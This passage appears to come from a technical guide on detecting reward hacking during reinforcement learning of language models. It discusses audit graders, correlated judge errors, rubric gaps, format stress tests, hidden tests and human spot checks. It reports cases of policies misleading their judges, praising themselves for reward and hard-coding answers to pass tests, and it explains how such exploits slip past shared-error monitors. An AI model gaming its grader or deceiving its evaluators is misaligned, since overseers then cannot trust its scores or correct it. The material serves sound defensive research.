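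GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B. The mix of error categories hardly changed during training, so a team can't rely on a shift in that mix as a warning. But a third of all false credits involved criteria that join two requirements, and a team can split these into separate criteria before training. The categories depend on GPT-5.4, which was also on the panel.

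### Starting level, rise and lower bound

An exploitation rate of 39% at the first checkpoint doesn't mean the policy has already learned to exploit the grader. Answers vary from one sample to the next, so some criteria become newly credited even if the policy hasn't changed, and the grader gets some of those wrong.

The error rates in the table show how large this effect can be. On medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini wrongly refuses credit in 6.8% of judgments and wrongly gives it in 10.3%. If 30% of criteria are actually met, which is roughly in line with the panel's scores for the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini would credit 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5% of all criteria, and 10.3/33.5, or 31%, of those credits would be false before any training. The same calculation gives 44% for GPT-4o-mini on science prompts, and 15% and 17% for GPT-OSS-120B. These percentages fall in the same order as the observed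 exploitation rates, so much of the difference in starting level comes from the graders rather than from anything the policy learned.

A team can measure this baseline by sampling the starting policy twice and treating the two sets of answers as consecutive checkpoints. A later rise above the baseline shows that training has changed the answers. The starting level still matters when choosing a grader, because at 63%, most of the credit the policy gains is false from the start.

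The rate can rise either because false credits increase or because honest progress slows. If 30 of 100 new credits are false at one checkpoint and 30 of 50 at another, the rate doubles from 30% to 60% only because valid credits fell from 70 to 20. The team has reason to intervene in either case, but it needs the counts as well as the rate to tell which happened.

Counting only unanimous rejections lowers the measured rate of false credit. In the feverish-child example, two of the three panel models rejected the dosing criterion, but it didn't count as false. A majority rule would have given a rate of 50% (5/10) instead of 30%. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds on the true rate.

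The bound depends on the panel's accuracy, and the panel can also unanimously reject a criterion that an expert would accept. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with about 3,200 expert judgments in each domain. The unanimous verdict had a macro-F1 of 80.5 on medical criteria and 80.3 on science criteria. Macro-F1 averages accuracy measures for the "met" and "not met" labels and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. The comparison used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so it doesn't test the panel on answers that training has shaped to score well with a grader. The panel also applied the same rubric as the training grader, so finding faults in the rubric requires judges who don't use it.

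### Checking a model grader against a rule

A program can serve as the audit grader where success leaves a trace in software. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, trained agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their tasks involved the Chrome browser, the Impress presentation program and the operating system. During training, a model grader supplied the reward while the rule-based checks of the OSWorld benchmark judged the same attempts. The table gives the changes over 75 steps for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percentage points and averaged over the three kinds of task:

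| Training grader | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in rule-based pass rate | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

Of the 30.1 points that the policy gained under CUAJudge, 25 did not show up under the rules. CUAJudge was stricter than the rules at first, so a team that looked only at the starting gap would have thought it safer than SeekJudge. Partway through the run, the gap crossed zero, and the two pass rates would have seemed to agree perfectly.

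Wan and colleagues don't identify what the policy learned to exploit. In a separate test, they found that CUAJudge, running on a small model, became more lenient as it read more screenshots at once, even when the decisive one was always included. A policy could learn to exploit this error, but there is no evidence that this policy did.

A small rise in the gap doesn't guarantee good training. OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, 2.9 points, but agents trained with it succeeded on only 25.6% of test tasks. The success rate was 25.1% with CUAJudge, 31.6% with SeekJudge and 30.2% when the rules supplied the reward.

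The rules also make mistakes. On a separate benchmark of about 1,000 attempts, a model judge and the rules disagreed 71 times, and a human reviewer who didn't know which grader had given which verdict agreed with the model judge on 48. If a policy learns valid solutions that a rule fails to recognize, the gap widens without any exploitation. A team should read some of the disputed outputs before it attributes the gap to the training grader.

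### What an audit costs

A rule-based check can run on every training attempt, but a panel of frontier models is more expensive. In the setup of Mahmoud and colleagues, one call covers all the criteria for an answer, so grading 300 answers with three models takes 900 calls per checkpoint, or 18,000 for a run with 20 checkpoints. The medical runs used 12,519 training prompts, 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the data, which comes to about a million calls to the training grader. The panel would add 1.8% to the number of calls, but 54% to the grading bill if each panel call costs 30 times as much as a training call.

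A cheaper audit grader may be enough for routine checks. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 against the medical experts and 80.1 against the science experts, within the panel members' range of 79.4 to 81.3. A team that trains with a weaker grader could audit with GPT-OSS-120B and keep the full panel for suspicious results. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that is calculated from the policy's probabilities and needs no second grader.

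### Sampling error

A small audit can show a rise by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from using a limited set of prompts, from prediction noise, which comes from the random variation in a model's answers. With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{prediction}}/K}{n}$$

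Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the prediction noise, while using more prompts also reduces the data noise. Comparing results on the same prompts removes much of the data noise, because a hard prompt lowers both scores.

Scoring the same answers with both graders gives a more precise estimate of the gap between their scores than giving each grader different answers. Suppose each grader's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two graders' scores have a correlation of 0.8. With 300 shared answers, the standard error of the gap is about 0.009. If each grader scored a different set of 300 answers, the standard error would be about 0.020, and the team would need about five times as many answers per grader to get the same precision.

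The exploitation rate is less precise because it uses only newly credited criteria. With 1,000 of them and a rate of 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points if the judgments are independent. The real error is larger because judgments about the same answer tend to be correlated. Resampling whole prompts, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, accounts for this correlation.

### Setting an alarm and a schedule

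The two samples from the starting policy also help set an alarm threshold, because they show how much the gap changes when nothing has been learned. Suppose the change in the gap has a standard error of 0.012. An alarm set at two standard errors, or 0.024, goes off by chance in about 2.3% of checks, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 19 independent checks is 35%. At three standard errors, or 0.036, the chance over 19 checks falls to about 2.5%. CUAJudge's unconfirmed rise of 25 points would far exceed either threshold.

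The onset rule of Lyu and colleagues, a 5-point rise at two consecutive checks of 200 answers each, can also serve as an alarm. It works well for patterns that are rare at first. If 2% of answers are wrong but accepted at step 0, a 5-point rise is more than three standard errors. If 30% are, as can happen with fluent mistakes, the same rise is only about 1.1 standard errors, and a single check exceeds the threshold by chance about 14% of the time. Requiring two consecutive checks lowers this only to about 5%, because both are compared with the same step 0 measurement, which may have been too low.

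Some audit graders rate each answer for suspicious behavior instead of scoring its quality. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes graders that rate answers from 0 to 10, with a cutoff that flags 5% of clean answers. The cutoff is set separately for each grader and task, because graders use different parts of the scale. On 200 clean answers, such a grader raises about 10 flags, give or take three, so 20 flags in a batch of that size are cause for concern.

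Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 steps, which was often enough to follow a rise that lasted hundreds of steps but would be too infrequent for Haosen Wang's fastest pairing, where exploitation began after about 13 steps on average. A team could have one audit grader score 100 answers every 10 steps, and have the full panel score 300 answers as soon as the gap rises by two standard errors. The routine checks would take 250 calls per 25 steps instead of 900, and the team wouldn't have to wait for the next scheduled check to confirm a suspicious result.

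## Errors the held-out grader shares or cannot see

A small score gap doesn't prove that the policy has improved. The gap is the difference between two biases, so over a run it changes by

$$\Delta G = \Delta B_{\text{train}} - \Delta B_{\text{audit}}$$

If both biases grow at the same rate, the gap stays where it was.

Suppose that for every 100 extra words, regardless of content, the training grader adds 0.040 to an answer's score and the audit grader adds 0.035. During training, the answers grow by 400 words while their true quality falls by 0.05. The training grader's score rises by 0.16 − 0.05 = 0.11, and the audit grader's rises by 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09. The gap widens by only 0.02, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.024 in the earlier example, so the alarm does not trigger even though the answers have become worse.

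If the audit grader has a fraction $c$ of the training grader's bias, the gap shows only $1 - c$ of the inflation. In this example $c$ is 0.875, so the inflation is eight times the change in the gap. If the audit grader rewards length more than the training grader, the gap shrinks as exploitation grows.

### What the rubric leaves out

Graders that use the same rubric share its omissions. In the feverish-child example, an answer could include a paragraph of false claims about antibiotics without losing a point, because no criterion mentions antibiotics. If both graders judged every criterion correctly, the gap between their scores would be zero despite the false claims.

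Mahmoud and colleagues found a case like this in their medical run with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The run looked healthy because the panel's score rose along with the training grader's and the exploitation rate stayed flat. They had the panel compare the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

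The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward including things. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on things to include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 42.5%, while its result on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

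Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). This suggests they contained more errors mostly because they made more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the decline. Their rubric-free prompt also told the judges to mark down long lists with several mistakes, which probably accounts for some of the reversal. That instruction is reasonable for medical advice, but it means the judges still had a criterion to apply.

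HealthBench didn't reveal the problem either. This policy's score on it rose too, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76.1% of their weight is on things to include. When rubric-free judges compared answers to HealthBench prompts, the reversal was weaker, occurring on 237 of 718 prompts, and overall quality fell by 0.24 points.

A stronger training grader reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. On medical prompts, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. On science prompts, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

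### How often language models make the same mistakes

Graders can also share errors that don't come from the rubric. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

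Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others, with the judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. An audit grader stronger than the policy could overrate the policy in the same way.

Correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent votes is

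$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Using different families helped little, since the correlation was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

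When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. However, the correlation between the judges' errors was just as high (0.44) on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

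Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Independent votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
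| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models from different companies had the most strongly correlated errors. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they err together on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. If one were the training grader and the other the audit grader, the audit would miss about 60% of the training grader's errors.

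The audit works much better when the training grader is weak. The errors of frontier and open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. At their average error rates of 11% and 34%, respectively, a frontier model would repeat about 14% of an open-weight model's errors. This complicates the previous section's comparison between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger grader makes fewer mistakes, but the panel may share more of those that remain, so the measured exploitation rate may have fallen partly because the panel missed them.

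These correlations come from judgments with a fixed right answer, and they may differ for rubric criteria. Wrong benchmark labels inflate the correlations, because every accurate judge then appears to make the same mistake. The effect is greatest for the frontier models, which make few other errors.

### When training finds the shared errors

The rates above describe ordinary outputs, but the outputs of a policy in training may contain far more shared errors than a benchmark does.

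Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used the largest model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold" judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on these scores. Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned partly by imitating the gold judge's. The small judges then supplied the reward for training three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The gold judge evaluated the policies on 1,000 held-out prompts but never supplied the reward, so it acted as an audit grader.

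The audit worked for judges that scored directly. The policies' scores from their own judges rose to almost 9, while their gold-judge scores eventually fell. With reasoning judges, the gold-judge scores rose too, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then quickly. A team that watched only the two scores would have thought these runs had succeeded. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these policies, they found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what the user asked.

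The deception also worked on a judge that played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy's creative writing 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A policy trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs reached 90.8%. But the first policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, and the two Qwen policies trained with the same kind of judge did not do as well on the benchmark.

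When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without having them imitate the gold judge's reasoning, the gold judge did detect the exploitation. In a standard test, a 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way agreed with the gold judge almost as well as one trained by imitation (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Imitation may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, or the other judges may have had easier weaknesses of their own, which the policies found first. Either way, a team has reason to avoid an audit grader that helped train the training grader, and it can learn little about which weaknesses the two share from their agreement on ordinary answers.

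A milder example comes from CHERRL, in which Wang and colleagues gave a policy a bonus for self-praise on instruction-following tasks. Its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score went from 10.3 to 10.5. The policy trained without the bonus scored 8.5 on Arena-Hard, so the exploiting policy did better by that measure. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores for some of the habits the policies had learned. The self-praising policy may also have praised itself less on Arena-Hard prompts, and differences of one or two points at such low scores are weak evidence. The exploiting policy that learned the fixed layout did score worse on Arena-Hard, falling to 7.0.

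CHERRL's score gap also misses any natural bias in the model that produces its scores, because the clean and biased scores both come from that model and the bias cancels out.

### Choosing a panel by its errors

Panels drawn from several model families remove errors peculiar to one model, but the correlations show that models from different companies can still make the same errors. Agreement within a panel also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, yet the unanimous verdict matched human experts no better than the best single member did.

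A team can directly measure the correlation between graders' errors by having people label a few hundred outputs and recording which ones each candidate grader gets wrong. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items. Outputs from a late checkpoint are more informative than benchmark answers because they show whether the graders share the errors that the policy has learned to trigger.

Adding weaker graders makes a panel more independent but less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the mixed panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right less often than that of the three frontier models. The average correlation between graders can also be misleading, because it may fall even as the majority becomes less reliable if a few graders fail together on some outputs.

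### Comparing answers without the rubric

Comparing answers without a rubric can reveal what the rubric omits. The judges see a question, the trained policy's answer and the starting model's answer, and choose the better answer. Each judge needs to see the pair in both orders, because models tend to favor an answer because of its position. Three judges therefore require six calls per prompt.

The comparison can be small and still detect a reversal like the one in the medical run. With 50 prompts, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a 78% preference for the untrained model would be four standard errors from an even split. A comparison of this size takes 300 calls, while the panel's usual audit takes 900. Once a team knows what is missing, it can add criteria to the rubric.

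This method can't detect weaknesses that the judges have without a rubric. Arena-Hard-V2 itself compares pairs of answers, and GPT-4.1 preferred the misleading answers.

### Changing the form but not the content

Another approach tests the training grader directly, without a second grader whose errors could cancel out. If an answer's score depends on its layout, changing the layout should change the score. Su's test used the same idea when it reformatted an untrained model's answers.

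Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn it into a detector. For each answer they create five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and keep the length within 5%. They create five more that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. Automatic checks reject versions whose meaning has changed too much. The grader scores all ten, and the detector calculates

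$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the original score minus the average score of the changed versions. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The detector flags an answer if $S$ exceeds a threshold chosen on human-labeled examples.

In one example of a good summary, the score dropped by 0.08 when the format changed and by 0.15 when the content changed, so $S$ was 0.35. In an example of exploitation, the score dropped by 0.31 when the format changed but rose by 0.12 when the content changed, which gives an $S$ of 1.6. Akter and colleagues state that $S$ lies between 0 and 1, but that holds only if the score drops in both cases. Paraphrasing is also an imperfect test of content, since a good paraphrase keeps the content the same.

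Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged outputs that were exploits) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploits that the detector flagged) on 1,200 human-labeled outputs. These overall figures match those for summaries graded by GPT-4, the best of eight combinations of task and grader. The other seven had a precision of 70% to 73% and a recall of 74% to 77%, which may be a better guide to the detector's overall performance.

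Exploits made up 17.1% of the labeled outputs. In 1,000 such outputs, the detector would correctly flag about 134 of 171 exploits and wrongly flag about 47 other outputs. Early in a run, when perhaps 2% of outputs are exploits, it would correctly flag about 16 of 20 exploits per 1,000 outputs and, at the reported false-positive rate of 6.2%, wrongly flag about 61 others. A rise in the share of flagged outputs is therefore more informative than any single flag. The false-positive rate was 18.3% when the reformatted versions failed the checks on meaning.

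The method finds only the kinds of exploitation that the changes target. A reformatted answer still contains the same false claims about antibiotics, and if the rubric doesn't penalize them, the score won't change.

### Held-out program tests

For code, a team can hide some of the tests from the policy. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may have been written to fit the visible cases instead of solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave 154 hard programming problems to three commercial coding agents and hid 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. The study evaluated finished models, not a training run.

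On the 145 problems with clear specifications, the hidden tests flagged nine programs. Five contained either answers written for specific tests or shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that each failed one hidden test. Three more shortcut solutions passed every test, visible and hidden.

Hidden tests can share the faults of the visible ones. Gabor and colleagues drew both from the same collection, so the hidden tests also missed difficult cases that the collection rarely covered. Tests written separately would give a more independent check, for the same reason that an audit grader needs different biases from the training grader.

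Language models that read the programs did better. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known exploits. However, there were only 12 confirmed exploits across all the problems, and the researchers didn't read every unflagged program. Hidden tests take little compute, so a team can run them on every program and use the model judge only on a sample that includes programs that passed every test.

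### Keeping the audit out of the reward

An audit grader loses its value once its verdicts enter the reward. Training then also favors outputs that trigger the grader's systematic errors, and its agreement with the training grader is no longer independent evidence. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of similar or higher accuracy when their verdicts affected the reward, because random errors contain no pattern for the policy to learn.

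## Human spot checks: how many, which outputs, and what people miss

An audit grader can miss an exploit because it shares the training grader's mistakes or its rubric. People who read the policy's answers may not make the same mistakes, and they can notice something odd that no criterion covers. But people read slowly. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of automated graders, names cost and disagreement between annotators as obstacles to using human labels for continuous evaluation during training. A team therefore has to decide how many outputs people should read at each checkpoint, and which ones.

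### How many outputs to read

If a share $p$ of the policy's outputs contain an exploit, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen outputs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a team must read

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

outputs, rounded up. If readers recognize only half of the exploits in front of them, $p/2$ takes the place of $p$. The table assumes 12 checkpoints and three minutes of reading per output:

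| Prevalence | Outputs per checkpoint, readers recognize every exploit | Total hours | Outputs per checkpoint, readers recognize half | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 8 | 29 | 17 |
| 5% | 59 | 35 | 119 | 71 |
| 1% | 299 | 179 | 598 | 359 |

Few teams could review as many outputs as the last row requires. The first row requires far fewer, but waiting for 20% prevalence leaves little time to act if the exploit spreads as fast as the rewarded words did in CHERRL.

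A team can find an exploit over several checks. Suppose people read 20 outputs per checkpoint while the exploit's prevalence doubles each time, from 1% at the first checkpoint to 8% at the fourth. After four hours of reading in total, they have a 95% chance of having seen at least one example. If they recognize only half of the examples they see, their chance of catching at least one is 78%.

Reviewers may not recognize a pattern from one odd answer, so they may need to see two. If 5% of outputs contain an exploit, it takes a random sample of 59 to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 93 to have the same chance of including at least two. A sample with no exploits can still miss rarer ones. If 2% of outputs contain an exploit, a random sample of 59 will include none about 30% of the time.

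Having a second person read the same outputs is an inefficient way to find more exploits. If 1% of outputs contain an exploit and each reader independently recognizes half of the exploits they see, two readers together recognize 75%. They need to read 398 outputs each, or 796 readings in total, for a 95% chance of catching at least one exploit. If they read different outputs, they need only 598 readings in total. Second readings are still useful for measuring how often readers agree. Reading more outputs won't help find an exploit that nobody on the team can recognize.

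### Which outputs to read

When exploits are rare, most randomly chosen outputs are ordinary answers. Reviewers are more likely to find exploits among the outputs the training grader scored highest, because training reinforces whatever earns high scores. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs contain an exploit and 15 of those are among the 100 highest-scored. To have a 95% chance of finding one, a reviewer would need to read about 149 outputs chosen at random from the whole set, but only 19 from the top 100. Reading the top outputs fails when an exploit appears mostly in bad answers. In CHERRL, an answer containing self-praise had a clean score of 0.3 but received 0.8, which could still leave it outside the top group.

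Outputs on which the training and audit graders disagree most are also worth reading, though they won't include errors that both graders make. Newly credited criteria are quicker to check, because the reader judges one criterion instead of a whole answer. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected 39% of the new credits at the first checkpoint. At that rate, a sample of seven new credits has at least a 95% chance of including a false one. The reader should count the errors and record what misled the grader.

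Comparing early and late answers to the same prompt makes a gradual change visible. Wang and colleagues suggest first finding a candidate feature, then measuring how common it is at a few widely spaced checkpoints, and then reading outputs from more closely spaced checkpoints where the feature starts to become more common. Looking only at the two ends of the run isn't enough to show when the change began. An automated detector that did so placed one onset at step 631 instead of step 116.

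Once a reader has named the feature, a program can often count it in every saved output. The counting rule has to exclude ordinary uses. When counting the three-part layout in CHERRL, Wang and colleagues ignored plain lists of three items because many tasks call for them.

### Recovering the true prevalence from a targeted sample

Targeted reading finds more exploits but exaggerates how common they are. The remedy is to weight each output by the inverse of its chance of selection, a method that *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson:

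$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{read}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs in the full set, $y_i$ is 1 if output $i$ contains the exploit, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the team chose to read it.

Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs and reads 50 of the 100 highest-scored and 50 of the other 900, chosen at random within each group. It finds ten exploits in the top group and one in the rest, so exploits make up 11% of the outputs it read. Because the team read 1 in 2 of the top outputs but only 1 in 18 of the others, the weighted estimate for all 1,000 is (10 × 2 + 1 × 18)/1,000, or 3.8%.

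A single exploit from the larger group accounts for nearly half of that estimate. The estimate's standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, almost the same as for 100 outputs chosen at random from the whole set, but the targeted sample produced 11 examples to study where a random one would have produced about four. If the team had read only the top group, it could not have estimated the prevalence in the rest, however it weighted the results.

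### Correcting many automated grades with a few human ones

Human labels can also correct the grader's pass rate. Suppose the training grader accepts 70% of 2,000 outputs from one checkpoint. People then label 100 more outputs, chosen at random from the same checkpoint, and accept 58, while the grader accepts 71. The grader's pass rate is 13 points too high on this sample, and subtracting 13 points from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 57%.

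Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate as

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat{y}_j - y_j\right)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is now the grader's pass rate on the large set, $m$ is the number of human-labeled outputs, and $\hat{y}_j$ and $y_j$ are the grader's and the person's verdicts on output $j$, each 1 or 0. The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, provided that the people's labels are right and the team chose the labeled outputs at random. Its variance can be written as

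$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d - b^2}{m}$$

where $n$ is the size of the large set, $p$ is the grader's true pass rate, $d$ is the share of outputs on which the grader and people disagree, and $b$ is the grader's average excess.

The automated grades help more when they match people's grades more often. If the grader wrongly accepted 16 of the 100 outputs and wrongly rejected three, the standard error is 4.3 points, compared with 4.9 for the human labels alone. Adding the 2,000 automated grades therefore makes the estimate about as precise as 133 human labels would. If the grader wrongly accepted only seven outputs and wrongly rejected one, the standard error would be 2.9 points, about as precise as 265 human labels. A grader that often errs in both directions can make the estimate worse than human labels alone. A variant called PPI++ avoids this by giving such a grader's verdicts less weight.

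Chen and colleagues proved, and confirmed in simulations, that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than the older approach of estimating the grader's two error rates and correcting for them. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference to rank models. With only 5% of the items labeled, the uncertainty ranges contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time on three benchmarks.

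During reinforcement learning, the correction goes out of date. A grader that was 4 points too generous at step 0 may be 13 points too generous at step 200, because the policy has learned which outputs the grader wrongly accepts. The team therefore needs fresh labels from each checkpoint. The change in the correction also gives an imprecise measure of exploitation. If the grader and people disagreed on 12 of 100 outputs at step 0 and on 19 of 100 at step 200, the 9-point rise in the correction has a standard error of about 5.4 points. For the rise to equal three standard errors, the team would need around 325 labels, or 16 hours of reading, per checkpoint.

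### Combining the two methods

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combined the correction with unequal sampling:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{y}_i + (y_i - \hat{y}_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if a person labeled output $i$ and 0 otherwise. Every output contributes the grader's verdict, and the labeled ones also contribute a weighted correction. The variance is lowest when people read most where the grader's expected error is largest. In experiments on surveys, census data and proteins, this saved up to about 80% of the labels that ordinary sampling would have needed.

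Nobody knows in advance where a grader's errors are largest, so Zrnic and Candès used the model's uncertainty as a guide. This is risky here because a grader may assign very low uncertainty to an output that exploits it. Human readers would then see few exploits, and each one they saw would carry a very large weight in the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) demonstrated the problem on a survey of voters, where targeted sampling with poor uncertainty scores gave noisier estimates than choosing people at random.

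One proposed remedy is to mix uniform sampling with sampling based on uncertainty scores, in proportions that depend on how reliable the scores are. Suppose a team can read 10% of its outputs and sets each output's selection probability to 5% plus an amount based on its uncertainty score. Every output then has at least a 5% chance of selection, so no output's inverse-probability weight exceeds 20.

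Readers who find something suspicious will want to look for more of it. The extra outputs they read should not count toward the estimate, because most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier labels, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

### Blinding and written criteria

A reader who knows that an answer comes from a late checkpoint may find exploitation because they expect it, and one who sees a high score may check less carefully. Blinding readers to the step, the score and each other's labels prevents both. Blinding is only partial when training changes how the answers look. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the average answer nearly tripled in length, so readers could often guess which answer was the later one.

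Wang and colleagues ran a blinded audit of CHERRL. Five of them labeled the same 120 answers, drawn in equal numbers from before, around and after onset in four runs. After practicing on separate examples, they used a written definition of the feature to mark it as absent, weak or dominant. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.897. All five gave the same label to 85 answers, and in 34 of the other 35 the labels differed by one level.

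These readers had designed the experiment and knew which feature to look for. Even so, on 17 of the 120 answers, at least one of them marked the feature absent while another saw it. Readers who don't know what to look for would probably miss more.

The criteria also need to settle questions of interpretation. Mahmoud and colleagues told their graders to reject a criterion if any required part was missing, but to accept a single example when the criterion listed several after "such as". A reader who didn't know the second rule would reject answers that the grader had correctly accepted, and the team would mistake the disagreement for a grader error.

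Changing readers during a run can cause similar confusion. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts judged models' answers about business decisions, cautions that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. If a team has to replace its readers, the new ones can relabel some old outputs to show how much of any change comes from the readers.

### How closely automated graders match people

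Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel models with medical and science experts on 100 prompts in each field. The models' macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 are in the range of experts' agreement with one another on two benchmarks of professional questions, so part of the remaining difference between models and experts may come from disagreement among experts.

GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science for agreement with experts, only about four to six points below GPT-OSS-120B, but it wrongly gave credit far more often during training. Measuring agreement on ordinary answers can therefore make a weak grader look nearly as safe as a strong one.

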